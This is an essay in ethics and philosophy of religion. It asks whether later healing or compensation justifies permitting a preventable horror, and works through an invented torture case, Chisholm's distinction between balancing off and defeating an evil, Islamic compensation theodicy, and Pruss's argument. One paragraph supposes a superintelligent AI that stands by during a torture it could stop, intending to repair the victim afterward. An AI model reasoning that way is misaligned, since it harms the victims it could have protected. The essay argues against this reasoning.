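# Whether Later Repair or Compensation Can Justify Permitting Preventable Horrors

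## The question and the terms it needs

A person who chose not to prevent a terrible harm can sometimes pay for the victim's treatment afterwards, give back what she lost, or make the rest of her life better than it would have been. Ethicists and philosophers of religion ask whether this later repair can justify the earlier inaction. Most of the writing on the question concerns God, who in traditional belief could stop any evil and can also reward its victims without limit after death. The question also arises between people, whose courts order wrongdoers to pay damages, and it would arise for a machine that could heal almost any injury.

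### Ruth and Owen

This report uses one invented case throughout. Two men have locked a woman named Ruth in a cellar, where they torture her for three days to try to break her mind. She has done nothing to deserve it and has not agreed to it. Owen, a stranger to her, has known from the first hour. He holds a switch that would unlock the cellar and knock both men unconscious, and he could press it at no loss to himself and no risk to anyone. He doesn't press it because he sincerely thinks it valuable that people act on their own choices, including bad ones, and the switch would cut the men's choices short.

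When the men have gone, Owen goes in and uses all of his extraordinary healing powers. Within a week he has fully restored Ruth's body and mind. She sleeps well, trusts people, and remembers the three days without fear. Owen then makes sure she has fifty more years of health, friendship and work she loves. Near the end, a friend asks how her life has been, and she calls it wonderful.

Owen did not recruit the men or encourage them. His powers did not depend on the torture, so he could have pressed the switch and still given Ruth the fifty good years. His repair is more thorough than any real one, so a verdict against him cannot be blamed on inadequate healing.

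Without the healing, hardly anyone would defend Owen. Stephen Maitzen's *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism* (2009) discusses a real crime from 1983. Charles Rothenberg, who had lost a custody dispute, poured kerosene over his sleeping six-year-old son David and set him on fire. David survived with third-degree burns over ninety percent of his body. Maitzen holds that anyone who could have stopped this easily and without risk ought to have done so, and he counts this among the easy cases in ethics. A few people deny that morality ever requires one person to step in for another, but Maitzen thinks they misdescribe ordinary morality. This report accepts his view at least to the extent that Owen would have done wrong if he had let the torture run and then gone home, and the open question is what the healing changes.

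### The argument for Owen

Set out in steps, the argument on Owen's side runs as follows.

1. Owen's healing, and the life he gave Ruth afterwards, leave her no worse off on the whole.
2. Owen's standing back served some good, here the men's freedom to act on their own choices.
3. If permitting a harm serves some good, and the victim ends no worse off on the whole, then permitting it is permissible.
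4. So it was permissible for Owen to stand back.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them, and each hides a difficulty.

Step 1 depends on what we compare Ruth's situation with. She is no worse off than she was before the men took her. She is probably better off than if Owen had pressed the switch and done nothing more, because she would have missed the fifty years he arranged. But she is worse off, by three days of torture, than if he had pressed the switch and given her the fifty years anyway. Owen's defender needs one of the first two comparisons and has to explain why the third does not count.

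Step 2 requires very little. The good might go to the torturers, to onlookers, or even to the victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies*, Richard Swinburne counts it as a good for the victims of the transatlantic slave trade that their suffering was of use, for instance in giving other people the chance to respond well. If the good were large enough to outweigh the torture by itself, Owen would already be justified and the healing would add nothing. If it were trivial, few would take the argument seriously. The distinctive claim is about goods in between, which could justify letting Ruth suffer only if someone made it up to her later.

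The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is easy to leave out because it sounds like common sense. A medical example gives it some support. Maitzen imagines a vaccine that hurts but leaves everyone who receives it better off, even counting the pain, when no gentler procedure would bring the same benefit. He cannot see how anyone could have a duty to prevent the injection. *Does Ordinary Morality Imply Atheism?*, a reply to Maitzen, calls the general idea the Recipient's Benefit Principle: other things being equal, nobody can have a moral obligation to prevent an act that produces a net benefit for its recipient. The reply treats the principle as probably false because it has counterintuitive implications.

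Step 3 is looser than this principle in two ways. First, it requires only that the victim not lose on balance, while the principle requires that she gain. Maitzen thinks this matters little, since a guarantee that sufferers never lose on balance would be enough to threaten the duty to protect them. The second difference is larger, because a vaccine itself produces the benefit, whereas the torture did nothing for Ruth and everything good came from what Owen did later. Much of the dispute over repair is about whether this second difference matters.

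### The terms

Ruth's torture is what the American philosopher and Episcopal priest Marilyn McCord Adams, in *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God*, called a horrendous evil, or horror. She defines an evil as horrendous if doing or suffering it gives a reason to doubt that one's life could be "a great good to one on the whole". When a commentator took this for a test that each person applies to herself, Adams restated the definition to say that taking part in the evil gives *everyone* a reason to doubt that the participant's life can be a great good to her. Her clear examples include torture that aims at the disintegration of personality, slow death by starvation, having to choose which of one's children will live, and accidentally killing the people one loves best. Because the definition covers doing as well as suffering, the two men in the cellar are also participants in a horror.

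The reason for doubt is only *prima facie*, meaning it stands unless something outweighs or removes it. Calling Ruth's torture a horror therefore does not imply that it ruined her life. Adams also makes the test relative to the person, since "one bears easily what crushes another". She gives great weight to how a life has seemed to the person living it, but does not treat that as decisive, because habitual complainers misjudge their own lives.

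To permit a harm, in the sense used here, is to knowingly not prevent it when one could have. Owen permitted the torture and the men caused it. This distinction needs some care, because both Owen and the men could have prevented what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that several standard accounts of causation also count a failure to act as a cause. On these accounts, if the houseplants would have lived had their owner watered them, her neglect caused their death. Here, "causing" has a narrower sense that includes the men's blows but not Owen's failure to use the switch.

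Philosophers disagree about how much the difference between doing and allowing harm matters. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Frances Kamm doubts that the two are equivalent. She suggests that it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, to bring his victim back to life. On Warren Quinn's view, it takes much stronger reasons to justify doing a harm than allowing it, even though an unjustified letting die may be just as bad as an unjustified killing. If Quinn is right, Owen is easier to justify than someone who tortured Ruth himself and then healed her. Repair might then justify Owen without justifying the torturer, but if it fails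 to justify Owen, it fails to justify the torturer too.

Repair is any later act meant to make good a harm, and Owen's repair has two parts. Restoration gives back what was lost, as when he returns Ruth's health and peace of mind. Compensation sets a different good against the loss, in this case the fifty good years. The UN Committee against Torture makes a similar distinction in its guidance on what states owe to victims, which lists restitution and compensation as separate parts of reparation. The Committee accepts that a victim may consider restitution impossible because of the nature of the violation, and it holds that a state which only pays money has not met its obligations.

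A justification is a reason that makes an act or omission right at the time. An excuse removes blame from the agent without making the conduct right. In Maitzen's view, for example, the fact that a harm was accidental can excuse it but does not justify it. Owen has no excuse, because he knew and could have acted without any sacrifice, so if anything clears him it must be a justification. What he owes Ruth is a separate matter. As Maitzen points out, a court may require a person to compensate someone he has harmed, but that does not mean he was right to do the harm.

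### Three questions

Arguments about Ruth and Owen tend to slide between three questions, and it helps to give each a name.

- The whole-life question: is Ruth's life, with the three days in it, good for her on the whole?
- The permission question: was Owen right to leave the switch alone?
- The debt question: what does Owen owe Ruth now?

Step 1 of the argument is about the whole-life question, and step 4 answers the permission question. Only step 3 connects them. Without it, someone could believe everything Ruth says about her wonderful life and still think Owen did her a great wrong.

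The permission question can also have a clear yes when the whole-life question does not. A lifeguard with one boat may be right to row to five drowning swimmers and leave a sixth. That does nothing to make the sixth swimmer's life go well, so the answer to the whole-life question may be no, and the lifeguard may still owe his family an explanation and whatever comfort she can give.

Adams separates the questions, arguing that one can show *how* God could make a horror victim's life a great good to her without finding out *why* God permitted the horror. She compares the victim to a two-year-old who undergoes painful heart surgery. The child cannot understand her mother's reasons, but her mother's presence through the pain convinces her that her mother loves her. The mother does have a reason, since only the surgery can save the child's life. Adams grants that a loving God would also permit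 horrors only for a reason, but she thinks human beings are too immature to grasp it. Her answer to the whole-life question draws on the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's distinction between setting a good beside an evil and making the evil part of a larger good.

Owen healed Ruth only in the second week, but this does not settle whether he was permitted to leave the switch alone in the first. He knew on the first day that he could heal her, and he fully meant to. Because he already had this plan when he decided to leave the switch alone, his defender can offer the plan, and not only its later success, as part of his reason.

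### God, and a machine that can heal

Real cases seldom raise the permission question in this pure form, because the bystanders usually did not know, could not help, or would have run some risk. Adams (1988) observes in *Problems of Evil* that morally sufficient reasons for permitting evils ordinarily arise from some ignorance or weakness in the agent. God, as traditional theists conceive of him, has neither. In 1955 J. L. Mackie argued that the existence of evil is inconsistent with an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, assuming that a perfectly good being would eliminate evil as far as it could. Nelson Pike replied in 1963 that a being might permit suffering and still be perfectly good if it had "a morally sufficient reason". It is hard to say what reason could be sufficient for an agent who is neither ignorant nor weak. An account that proposes one is a theodicy. A defence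 aims to show only that God and evil could both exist, whether or not the reason it describes is the true one.

Horrors make the search harder. Alvin Plantinga, who has written some of the best-known defences, admits that people cannot conceive of a plausible reason why God would permit evils such as a young child's lingering death from leukaemia, as Adams reports. He and Pike therefore look for one very general reason that might cover all evils. Another response appeals to what God does afterwards. Theists who appeal to heaven can set endless happiness against suffering that ended. God is in Owen's position, but without any of Owen's limits. That is why the philosophy of religion has the most developed arguments for and against repair, and why people with no religious belief can use them.

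A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, would come nearer to Owen's position than any person has. No existing system can heal as he does. If one could, it would probably also be able to foresee and stop many of the harms it could heal, and it could less often plead ignorance or weakness as its abilities grew. It would still differ from God because its power would be limited, it could not promise anyone eternity, and people would have built it and could have had a say in what it should prevent. None of this appears in Step 3. A machine that accepted that step could stand by during a torture, sincerely intending to put everything right afterwards, and conclude that it had done nothing wrong.

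## Balancing off an evil and defeating it: Chisholm's distinction

Several philosophers think the value of a whole often depends on how its parts fit together. If so, weighing the three days against the fifty years may not settle how good Ruth's life is on the whole. Chisholm used this idea to distinguish two ways of making up for an evil. A good can balance off an evil simply by existing alongside it. A whole can also defeat an evil it contains, so that the whole is better than the evil's own badness would suggest. Owen's defender needs to know whether the fifty years balance off the evil of the three days or defeat it.

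### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, introduces the subject by asking how the value of a life relates to the value of its days. The simplest answer is that the value of the life is the sum of the values of its days. G. E. Moore denied in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that we may assume this kind of sum gives the value of wholes in general, and a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts is now called an organic unity. For example, an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. Moore's own first example was the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that consciousness by itself and a beautiful thing nobody sees each have little value, but that someone's awareness of the beautiful thing is worth far more than the two added together.

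Franz Brentano, a philosopher whose students included Edmund Husserl, had already explored similar ideas. Floyd (2019), in *Organic Unities*, lists three principles that Chisholm found in Brentano's work:

- Two different goods are better than two goods of the same kind, even if each is worth the same. A painting and a piece of music are better than two paintings.
- A situation that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total amount of good.
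- A wrong followed by sorrow, whether remorse or the pain of punishment, is better than the same wrong without sorrow, although sorrow is bad in itself.

The second principle doesn't help Owen, even though Ruth's torture came first and her life was far better afterwards. It compares a rising life with a falling one that has the same contents. At most, it shows that if Ruth had to be tortured, it was better for this to happen before the good years than after them, which is no reason to include torture in her life at all.

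Moore worked out the third principle in some detail. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he separated the value that arises purely from combining things, which he called the value something has *as a whole*, from the total value it has *on the whole*:

value on the whole = value as a whole + the values of the parts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crime counts as −10 and the criminal's pain under punishment as −8. If the fit between crime and punishment is worth +12, the total is −6, which is less bad than either evil alone but still bad. Moore saw no reason to think that a whole made up of wickedness and pain is ever positively good. His practical conclusion was that if one evil already exists, it may be worth adding another, quite apart from any further consequences.

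Moore thought the same about pity. Once someone is suffering, it is better for others to feel compassion than to feel nothing, but this does not make it good that the person suffers "in order that we may compassionate it". On this view, Owen has an excellent reason to heal Ruth in the second week but no reason to leave the switch alone in the first. Moore also accepted, in discussing theodicies, that evil might in principle be a necessary part of the greatest good, and not just a means to it. But he thought no argument of this kind had justified even the smallest evil that actually exists.

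### Chisholm's definitions

Chisholm introduced the idea of defeat in "The Defeat of Good and Evil", his 1968 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He developed it in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986), which also discusses what Brentano's theory means for the problem of evil. Balancing off is the simpler idea. The value of a good part of a whole offsets the disvalue of a bad part, and the whole is worth whatever remains.

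Chisholm's account of defeat starts from the idea of one thing being better than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*, he held that A is intrinsically better than B when anyone who contemplates just A and B is required to prefer A. The requirement is one of fittingness, so preferring B would be an incorrect response. Some things are neutral, such as the fact that there are stones, which calls for neither love nor hatred when considered apart from their usefulness. A good thing is better than a neutral thing, and a bad thing is worse.

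Lemos (1994), in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, reproduces the three definitions that Chisholm built on this basis. They apply to states of affairs, such as John's being pleased or Ruth's being in pain. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. **Part.** P is a part of Q when, necessarily, P obtains if Q obtains, and anyone who conceives Q also conceives P.
2. **Defeated goodness.** W defeats some of the goodness of G when G is a good part of W, G is better than W, and any bad part of W that is worse than W is also a part of G.
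3. **Defeated badness.** W defeats some of the badness of B when B is a bad part of W, B is worse than W, and any good part of W that is better than W is also a part of B.

Under the first definition, every state is a part of itself, so Lemos adds that "part" in the other two definitions must mean a proper part, one that does not itself contain the whole.

A whole defeats an evil when the whole is less bad than the evil and no separate good can account for the improvement. The last condition in the third definition matters most because it separates defeating an evil from balancing it off. If a whole is better than its bad part only because it also contains some independent good, that good has balanced the evil off. The condition makes an exception for goods inside the evil itself. Suppose the two men enjoyed torturing Ruth. Their enjoyment is bad, but part of it is their being pleased, which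 Chisholm would count as good. That good is already within the evil, so it is not an outside good that makes up for it.

Lemos thinks it is a merit of these definitions that they don't involve a sum of values. To apply them, we need only judge which of two states is better. Most people can judge whether fifty years of friendship are better than the same years with three days of torture added, even though nobody can say how many units of goodness those years contain.

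### Pleasure at another's pain

Chisholm's main example compares two equally strong pleasures, one that a person takes in what he believes to be Smith's pleasure and one that he takes in what he believes to be Jones's pain. Chisholm, like Brentano and Moore, thought the first pleasure better, because pleasure is a fitting response to another person's pleasure and an unfitting response to another person's pain.

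John's malicious pleasure in Mary's pain meets the second definition. His being pleased is a part of this whole, because he cannot be pleased at her pain without being pleased. Chisholm counts that part as good, and it is better than the whole. The definition also requires that the whole have no separate bad part worse than itself. Mary's pain is not a part of the whole, because she might be acting and John would still take malicious pleasure in what he thinks is her pain. The whole therefore has no such bad part, and John's malicious pleasure defeats some of the goodness of his being pleased.

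Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, names three degrees of defeat. If John's malicious pleasure is still good, but less good than plain pleasure, the value of the part is lessened (*mitigation*). If it is neither good nor bad, the value of the part is cancelled (*nullification*). If it is positively bad, the value of the part is reversed (*inversion*). Zimmerman finds it plausible that malicious pleasure is positively bad, but he doubts that Chisholm's account explains why.

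An evil can also be defeated. Chisholm's example is pain at one's own bad behaviour. The pain is bad but fitting, so the whole state of being pained at one's wrongdoing may be less bad than the pain alone, or even neutral or good. The wrongdoing is not part of this state, because someone can feel remorse for something he only imagines he did.

The remorseful person's attitude defeats only the badness of his own pain. The bad behaviour he regrets lies outside the whole and remains as bad as it was. Similarly, a friend's painful grief over what happened to Ruth may be less bad than it looks, or even good, but that does nothing to defeat the badness of her torture.

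### Ruth's three days

To defeat the torture, a whole must contain it. The simplest candidate is a life in which Ruth is tortured for three days and then lives happily for fifty years. The torture is a bad part of that life and is worse than the life as a whole, so the first two conditions of the third definition hold. The last condition fails because the fifty happy years are a good part of the life, are better than the same years with the torture added, and are not part of the torture. By Chisholm's definition, Owen's gift has balanced off the torture without defeating it. Adding more happy years would not change this, because they would still be separate from the torture.

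His defender needs a whole in which the torture has some role. One suggestion is that Ruth learned something in the cellar that later allowed her to help other victims. But this makes the torture a means, and Floyd, following Moore, insists that a means is different from a part. The same end could exist without that means, since Ruth might have learned what she needed from a survivor or from Owen. But an evil that is part of a good whole cannot be removed while the whole is kept, because a whole cannot exist without its parts.

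Courage is a better candidate. Suppose Ruth resisted the men bravely. She could not have been brave *under torture* without being tortured, so this whole does contain the torture. Chisholm's last condition still makes defeat difficult, because her brave state of mind is itself a good part of the whole. Suppose Owen had pressed the switch just after Ruth braced herself for the pain. She would have been brave without being tortured. If that would have been better than bravery with the torture, then the bravery is a separate good that is better than the whole, and the torture is not defeated. It follows from the definition that a whole containing a separate good can defeat an evil only if the whole is no worse than that good would be by itself, so adding the torture to Ruth's bravery would have to make things no worse.

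Moore did not think any real evil passes a test like this. He granted that compassion for real suffering seems better, as a whole, than compassion for imaginary suffering, but he thought real suffering always contained enough evil to make the total bad. A defender of Owen who disagrees with Moore has to claim that Ruth's bravery and her torture together were at least as good as her bravery alone, which is hard to believe about three days intended to destroy her mind. Adams, who borrowed Chisholm's contrast, looks for something much larger that could defeat a horror within the victim's own life.

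Defeat can also work against Owen. Suppose he is right that it is valuable for people to act on their own choices. The men chose to torture someone, so their choice resembles John's pleasure at Mary's pain in that something good in itself is directed at something terrible. If the object of a pleasure can cancel or reverse its value, the object of a choice may be able to do the same. The men's freedom in the cellar would then have been worth little or nothing, and step 2 of the argument for Owen, the claim that his standing back served some good, would be in doubt. Chisholm's example does not prove this, because freedom and pleasure may differ in how they get their value. But anyone who relies on defeat to explain away an evil should expect it to apply to goods as well.

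### Are there any organic unities?

All of this assumes that organic unities exist. In *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil* (2019), Noah Lemos considers three objections to the principle of organic unities: that it is incoherent, that it requires us to have conflicting attitudes to the same thing, and that its examples do not support it. He concludes that none of them is a good reason to reject the principle.

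The charge of incoherence concerns what it means for a part to contribute to a whole. On Moore's view, a part has the same value in every whole, but the difference it makes to the whole's value varies. John's being pleased is good, yet it seems to add nothing good to his malicious pleasure. It can sound as if his being pleased both does and does not count in favour of the whole. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, prefers to say that a part's value changes with its context, partly because he thinks values are essentially linked to reasons. John's being pleased would then not be good when its object is Mary's pain.

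The painting suggests how Moore's side could answer. The patch of colour is ugly on its own and still improves the picture, because how good something is and how much it contributes to the whole are separate questions. Moore's version also has an advantage when we consider victims. If the value of a part depends on its context, something that happened years later might make Ruth's agony less bad. On Moore's version, her agony stays exactly as bad as it was, whatever we think of her life as a whole.

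The second objection is called "evaluative schizophrenia". If John's being pleased is good, we ought to welcome it for its own sake while deploring the malicious pleasure it is part of. Zimmerman finds this odd, because he thinks there is nothing to celebrate when someone enjoys another's pain. But he accepts that mixed attitudes can be fitting when someone responds negatively to something bad, as when Jane is pained by Mary's pain. We can admire Jane's compassion and still be sorry that she is hurting. Someone who thinks a whole can defeat an evil needs this same mixture of regret for the part and approval of the whole. The objection is therefore much stronger against Chisholm's account of malicious pleasure than against his account of defeated evils.

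The third objection is the most serious, and most of the recent dispute has been about it. Zimmerman illustrates it with numbers that he admits are "plucked out of thin air". If John's malicious pleasure is worth −10 and his being pleased is worth +5, Moore's formula requires a value of −15 for the combination. But we might suspect that the −15 belongs to some part we overlooked. Perhaps Mary's pain should count as a part, even if John only imagines it, or perhaps the missing part is John's having an inappropriate emotion. If so, the value of the whole would be the sum of the values of its parts.

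Zimmerman prefers a different solution, on which John's being pleased has no value at all, not even neutral value. He thinks "John is pleased" leaves out too much for anyone to judge it, because the pleasure could be innocent or malicious, so the right attitude is to withhold judgment. He calls such states *evaluatively inadequate*. Only the fuller state, John's being pleased at Mary's pain, has a value, and it is bad. On this view, the whole has no good part to defeat.

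One of Lemos's replies to this proposal is that Zimmerman misapplies the method they both accept, which is to consider a state by itself and ignore its surroundings. By pointing out that John's pleasure might be malicious, Zimmerman seems to bring the surroundings back in. Zimmerman answers that he mentions the possibilities only to distinguish two states. "John is pleased" leaves open whether the pleasure is appropriate, while "John is *just* pleased" describes a pleasure that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. The second state may be good, but it is not part of malicious pleasure.

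Lemos's other main reply is simpler. Surely we should prefer John's being pleased to Jane's being in pain, and if we should, then both states have a value. Zimmerman responds that we should prefer the first only for the sake of the fuller states that must underlie each of them, such as a pleasure or pain of a definite length and strength. This response is consistent, but it explains away a judgment that most people would make without thinking about anything further. Lemos seems to have the stronger argument here.

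Zimmerman treats defeated evils differently. He is willing to accept that Jane's pain is bad, and worse than the compassion it is part of. He then suggests that her compassion has another part, her having an appropriate emotion, which is good and accounts for the difference in value. If he is right, Chisholm's examples of defeated evil are really examples of balancing off. Zimmerman says he has no argument for his suggestion but knows of no good reason to deny it.

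*Organic Unities and the Problem of Evil* (Zimmerman 2019), a reply to Lemos's paper, reexamines all three objections. It gives the most attention to evaluative inadequacy and argues that Lemos's answer to that objection may fail. If it does, Zimmerman thinks, some theodicists have made the problem of evil look easier than it is. After all, if evils can only be balanced off, a theodicy needs a good large enough to outweigh each horror and cannot rely on how the horror fits into a larger whole. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) reconsiders the assumption behind the debate, that much in ethics depends on whether values simply add up.

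Neither view helps Owen. If Lemos is right, organic unities exist, but Ruth's torture and her fifty good years do not form one merely by occurring in the same life. If Zimmerman is right, an evil can at most be balanced off, and the fifty good years already did that.

### From a good whole to permission

Even if someone found a good whole in which Ruth's torture is defeated, we would still need to ask for whom that whole is good. Zimmerman points out that the value at issue in debates over organic unities is impersonal, meaning that it makes the world better or worse. A malicious pleasure can make the world worse while benefiting the person who enjoys it. Conversely, Ruth's torture might belong to a whole that improves the world, perhaps by inspiring others, and still be only a loss to her. Defeat in this impersonal sense therefore does not answer the whole-life question, which asks how good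 Ruth's life is *for Ruth*.

Even if a whole is good, it is a further question whether permitting the evils in it is justified. Chisholm thought that defeat could help explain how God and evil might both exist. He rejected the idea that God uses evils as means to good ends, because an all-powerful being could reach those ends without them. But not even an all-powerful being could create a whole without one of its essential parts. Chisholm proposed, as something Brentano might have said, that some evils are necessary to enhance the goodness of the world and that the rest are defeated. He did not claim that this is true of the evils we actually find, and wrote that the wise theodicist would say that "he doesn't know".

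Floyd goes further, arguing that God can coexist with anything good, that some good wholes have evil parts, and that God can therefore coexist with those evil parts. He concludes that God has no duty to eliminate every evil, since eliminating the evil parts would destroy the good wholes. The argument may show that God and *some* evil are logically compatible, as it was designed to. It is much less convincing as an account of what a good agent may permit. On that reasoning, Ruth's contentment in old age would be enough to clear Owen. But a good whole can still be worse than something else the agent could have brought about.

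According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, a basic form of consequentialism holds that the rightness of an act depends only on whether its consequences are intrinsically better than those of any other act open to the agent. Even on this view, which ties right and wrong most closely to value, it is not enough that Ruth's life turned out well, because Owen could have pressed the switch and still given her the fifty years. On other theories, what we ought to do can also depend on what one person owes another, so Owen might have wronged Ruth even if the torture had been part of the best whole he could bring about.

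## Theodicies that rest on compensation after death

Believers in an afterlife think that God's gifts, unlike Owen's gift to Ruth, need not end when the recipient dies. Theologians of several traditions have used this to explain why God does not prevent so much suffering. They face the same difficulty as Owen, because a being who can give someone good years after a horror can usually give her the same years without it. Muslim theologians disagreed about a form of this difficulty a thousand years ago.

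### A debt that God pays

The Mu'tazilites, an early school of Islamic theologians, held that human reason can recognise good and evil, and that God is just by the standards reason recognises. ʿAbd al-Jabbar (d. 1024) belonged to the school's Basra branch. *Suffering in Mu'tazilite Theology* (Heemskerk, 2000) examines his teaching on pain, including how to judge those who inflict it and why God imposes it on his creatures.

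Part of his answer is the doctrine of *ʿiwad* (Arabic for "compensation"). Gimaret (2001), reviewing Heemskerk's book, summarises it as the view that God's justice obliges him to compensate suffering in this world or the next. The doctrine covers illness, disability and the injuries that people do to each other, so Ruth would have a claim to compensation even though human beings tortured her. *The Divine and Human Aspects of 'Ivad as a Deserve* counts it in the doctrine's favour that nobody gets away with a wrong.

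Theologians disagreed about whether God owes innocent sufferers compensation. According to WikiShia's *Al-A'wad*, an encyclopedia entry on the doctrine, most theologians who made God's justice a basic principle thought that innocent sufferers are entitled to it. The Shi'ite scholar al-Shaykh al-Mufid thought that they are not, and that God gives it out of kindness. Since unbelievers also receive the compensation, it cannot be a reward for faith.

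Neither answer settles whether compensation makes the pain right, and the school disagreed about this. Abu ʿAli al-Jubba'i is usually credited with the view that a large enough compensation is sufficient. His son Abu Hashim, after whom ʿAbd al-Jabbar's branch was named, thought that pain can be bad because it is unjust or because it is pointless, and that compensation deals only with the injustice. So he held that the pain must also serve a purpose. This purpose was usually said to be *lutf*, help from God, because suffering can move the sufferer, or people who see it, to take their duties seriously. ʿAbd al-Jabbar sided with Abu Hashim.

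To illustrate Abu Hashim's point, suppose a rich man pays a labourer generously to pour water from one bank of a river to the other until sunset, for no reason. The labourer has no complaint about the money, but the work is still pointless, and a wise employer would not have ordered it. Ruth's case is worse, because she suffered a horror and, unlike the labourer, did not agree to it.

Abu Hashim's position has the same structure as the argument for Owen, in which one step is that Ruth ends no worse off and another is that standing back served some good. Yıldız (2023) offers *ʿiwad* as an answer to modern arguments from pointless evil, such as William Rowe's from the 1970s. If Abu Hashim was right, compensation alone cannot answer Rowe, since God might fully compensate someone for an evil that achieved nothing. Saeedimehr, in *The Compensation Theodicy*, describes a Shi'ite version that relies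 on divine help as well as compensation, so it can also address the purpose of the pain.

Jewish thinkers who wrote in Arabic took up the debate. Saadia Gaon, who headed a rabbinic academy in what is now Iraq, argued in *The Book of Beliefs and Opinions* (933) that God sometimes sends suffering to an innocent person as a trial and rewards him in the world to come for bearing it. Moses Maimonides rejected this in *The Guide of the Perplexed* (c. 1190). He denied that the Torah teaches that God afflicts guiltless people to increase their reward, and he preferred the rabbinic saying that there is no suffering without sin. He also thought the Mu'tazilites had to carry their doctrine to absurd lengths, because if God owes compensation for all undeserved pain, he owes it even to a mouse that a cat has torn apart.

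A Mu'tazilite could accept that God compensates the mouse, and some people would think better of a God who did. Maimonides's own alternative is hard to apply to Ruth, because it implies that she must have done something to bring the cellar on herself. The doctrine of compensation at least lets us call her innocent. But the mouse example does show a problem with Abu ʿAli's simpler view. If compensation is enough to justify any pain, then no pain, however great or useless, could count as evidence that God had acted wrongly.

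### Pruss and the blink of an eye

The philosopher Alexander Pruss gives a short modern version of the compensation argument in a blog post called "The Blink Response to the Problem of Evil". He admits that he does not find the problem of evil compelling. He thinks the horrors of this life last no longer than a blink compared with an endless life, and he doesn't find it hard to believe that God could redeem or compensate for them in the time that follows. *A Compensatory Response to the Problem of Evil* (Beaty 2021) quotes the post at length in defending a similar view against James Sterba, who argues that a good God would prevent horrors.

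The comparison with a blink helps less than it seems to. Ruth's three days of torture were already only about one six-thousandth as long as the fifty good years that followed. Lengthening her life makes that fraction smaller but doesn't shorten the torture. Owen had to decide about the torture, and pressing the switch would have taken him less than a blink.

Besides the fraction, Pruss relies on familiar theodicies, which say that God permits evils for the sake of an orderly universe, human freedom, or the growth of character through difficulty. He thinks their defenders have explained reasonably well why these goods require God to permit evils, and that the only remaining doubt is whether the goods are worth evils so terrible. He gives two reasons to think they may be.

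The first is that the goods last for ever. If someone has formed her character by her own free choices, it will always be true that she did, and the beauty of an orderly world will survive in memory. The second concerns compensation. Pruss holds that a person typically has no obligation to prevent someone's suffering when two conditions hold:

- (a) preventing it would have destroyed an important good, and
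- (b) the person will compensate the sufferer to an extent much greater than the suffering.

Condition (a) corresponds to Abu Hashim's further purpose, and condition (b) is a generous *ʿiwad*. The principle is attractive for small harms. Suppose a conductor learns during a concert that the wind is about to flatten her neighbour's fence, which she could save by leaving at once. She finishes the concert and buys him a much better fence. Few people would say that she wronged him.

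It is hard to tell what this example supports, though, because a new fence almost fully replaces an old one, and the concert probably mattered more than the fence. Pruss's conditions are supposed to cover horrors, where it is not obvious that compensation can replace what was lost or that the good gained outweighs the loss. To see what compensation adds, we need to separate it from the good that prevention would have destroyed.

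### Why the size of the gift drops out

Let Ruth's torture count as −100 and Owen's later gift as +1000. Nobody can measure such things, and the figures only track what depends on what. Owen decides whether to press the switch and whether to give the gift, so there are four possible results. A third row covers the case where a further good, worth 150, can exist only if he lets the torture go on.

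| | No gift | Gift of 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Owen prevents the torture | 0 | 1000 |
| Owen permits the torture | −100 | 900 |
| Owen permits it, and a good of 150 depends on it | 50 | 1050 |

Owen's defender relies on comparing 900 with 0. But Ruth would have had 1000 with the gift and no torture, so permitting the torture is worse by 100, which is exactly how bad the torture was.

The same thing happens whatever the size of the gift. Write H for the harm, G for the gift, and D for any good that depends on the harm. Then

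value of permitting and giving = G + D − H

value of preventing and giving = G

and the difference is D − H. The gift appears on both sides and cancels. If Owen had given Ruth a million instead of a thousand, permission would still have been worse by 100. When a good of 150 depends on the torture, permission comes out ahead by 50, but it does so in the column without a gift as well.

Pruss's conditions can be met even when preventing the harm would have had a better result. Suppose the dependent good is important but smaller than the harm, say 60. Condition (a) holds because prevention would destroy an important good, and condition (b) holds because the benefit of 1000 is much greater than the harm of 100. Yet permitting the harm and giving the benefit yields 960, while preventing the harm and giving the benefit anyway yields 1000. If Pruss's principle clears Owen here, it must be as a principle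 about duties, on which adequate compensation removes the sufferer's complaint even when the agent had a better option. That principle is step 3 of the argument for Owen, restricted to important goods and generous compensation, and the figures don't support it.

A defender could reply that the gift is not really the same in both rows. One version of this reply fails because Owen can't justify permitting a harm by pointing to his own unwillingness to be generous without it. He might sincerely say that he would never have given Ruth fifty good years if the torture had not happened, because he wouldn't have thought of it, but whether to give them was his choice either way.

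Saadia suggests a better version. In explaining why God gives people commandments instead of simply making them happy, he held that a good someone has worked for is worth about twice as much as the same good received as pure kindness. If that were true of compensation, the fifty years might be worth 1000 to Ruth as payment and only 500 as a present, and permission would win by 900 to 500. The size of the gift would then matter, because the bonus grows with it. But Saadia's idea is plausible because the person worked for the good, and Ruth did not take on any work; men locked her in a cellar. It would be strange to tell her that health and friendship are worth double because she was tortured first.

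Limited resources can also make the size of a gift depend on whether the harm happens. A person with a fixed sum may keep some of it back in case he has to repair a harm, and spend it on something else if he doesn't. For him, an extra 100 for the victim is a cost of permitting the harm, which he can weigh against what permitting it achieves. Ordinary compensation between people usually works like this. An unlimited giver has no reason to hold anything in reserve for victims alone, so the argument from compensation is weakest for him.

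Even where permitting the horror yields the greater total, that total doesn't show who receives the good. If the further good of 150 goes to other people, Ruth has 900 when she could have had 1000. The gift keeps her life from being a sacrifice on the whole, which might matter a great deal to whether the arrangement is fair to her, but it doesn't make up the missing 100.

### Swinburne on what a benefactor may do

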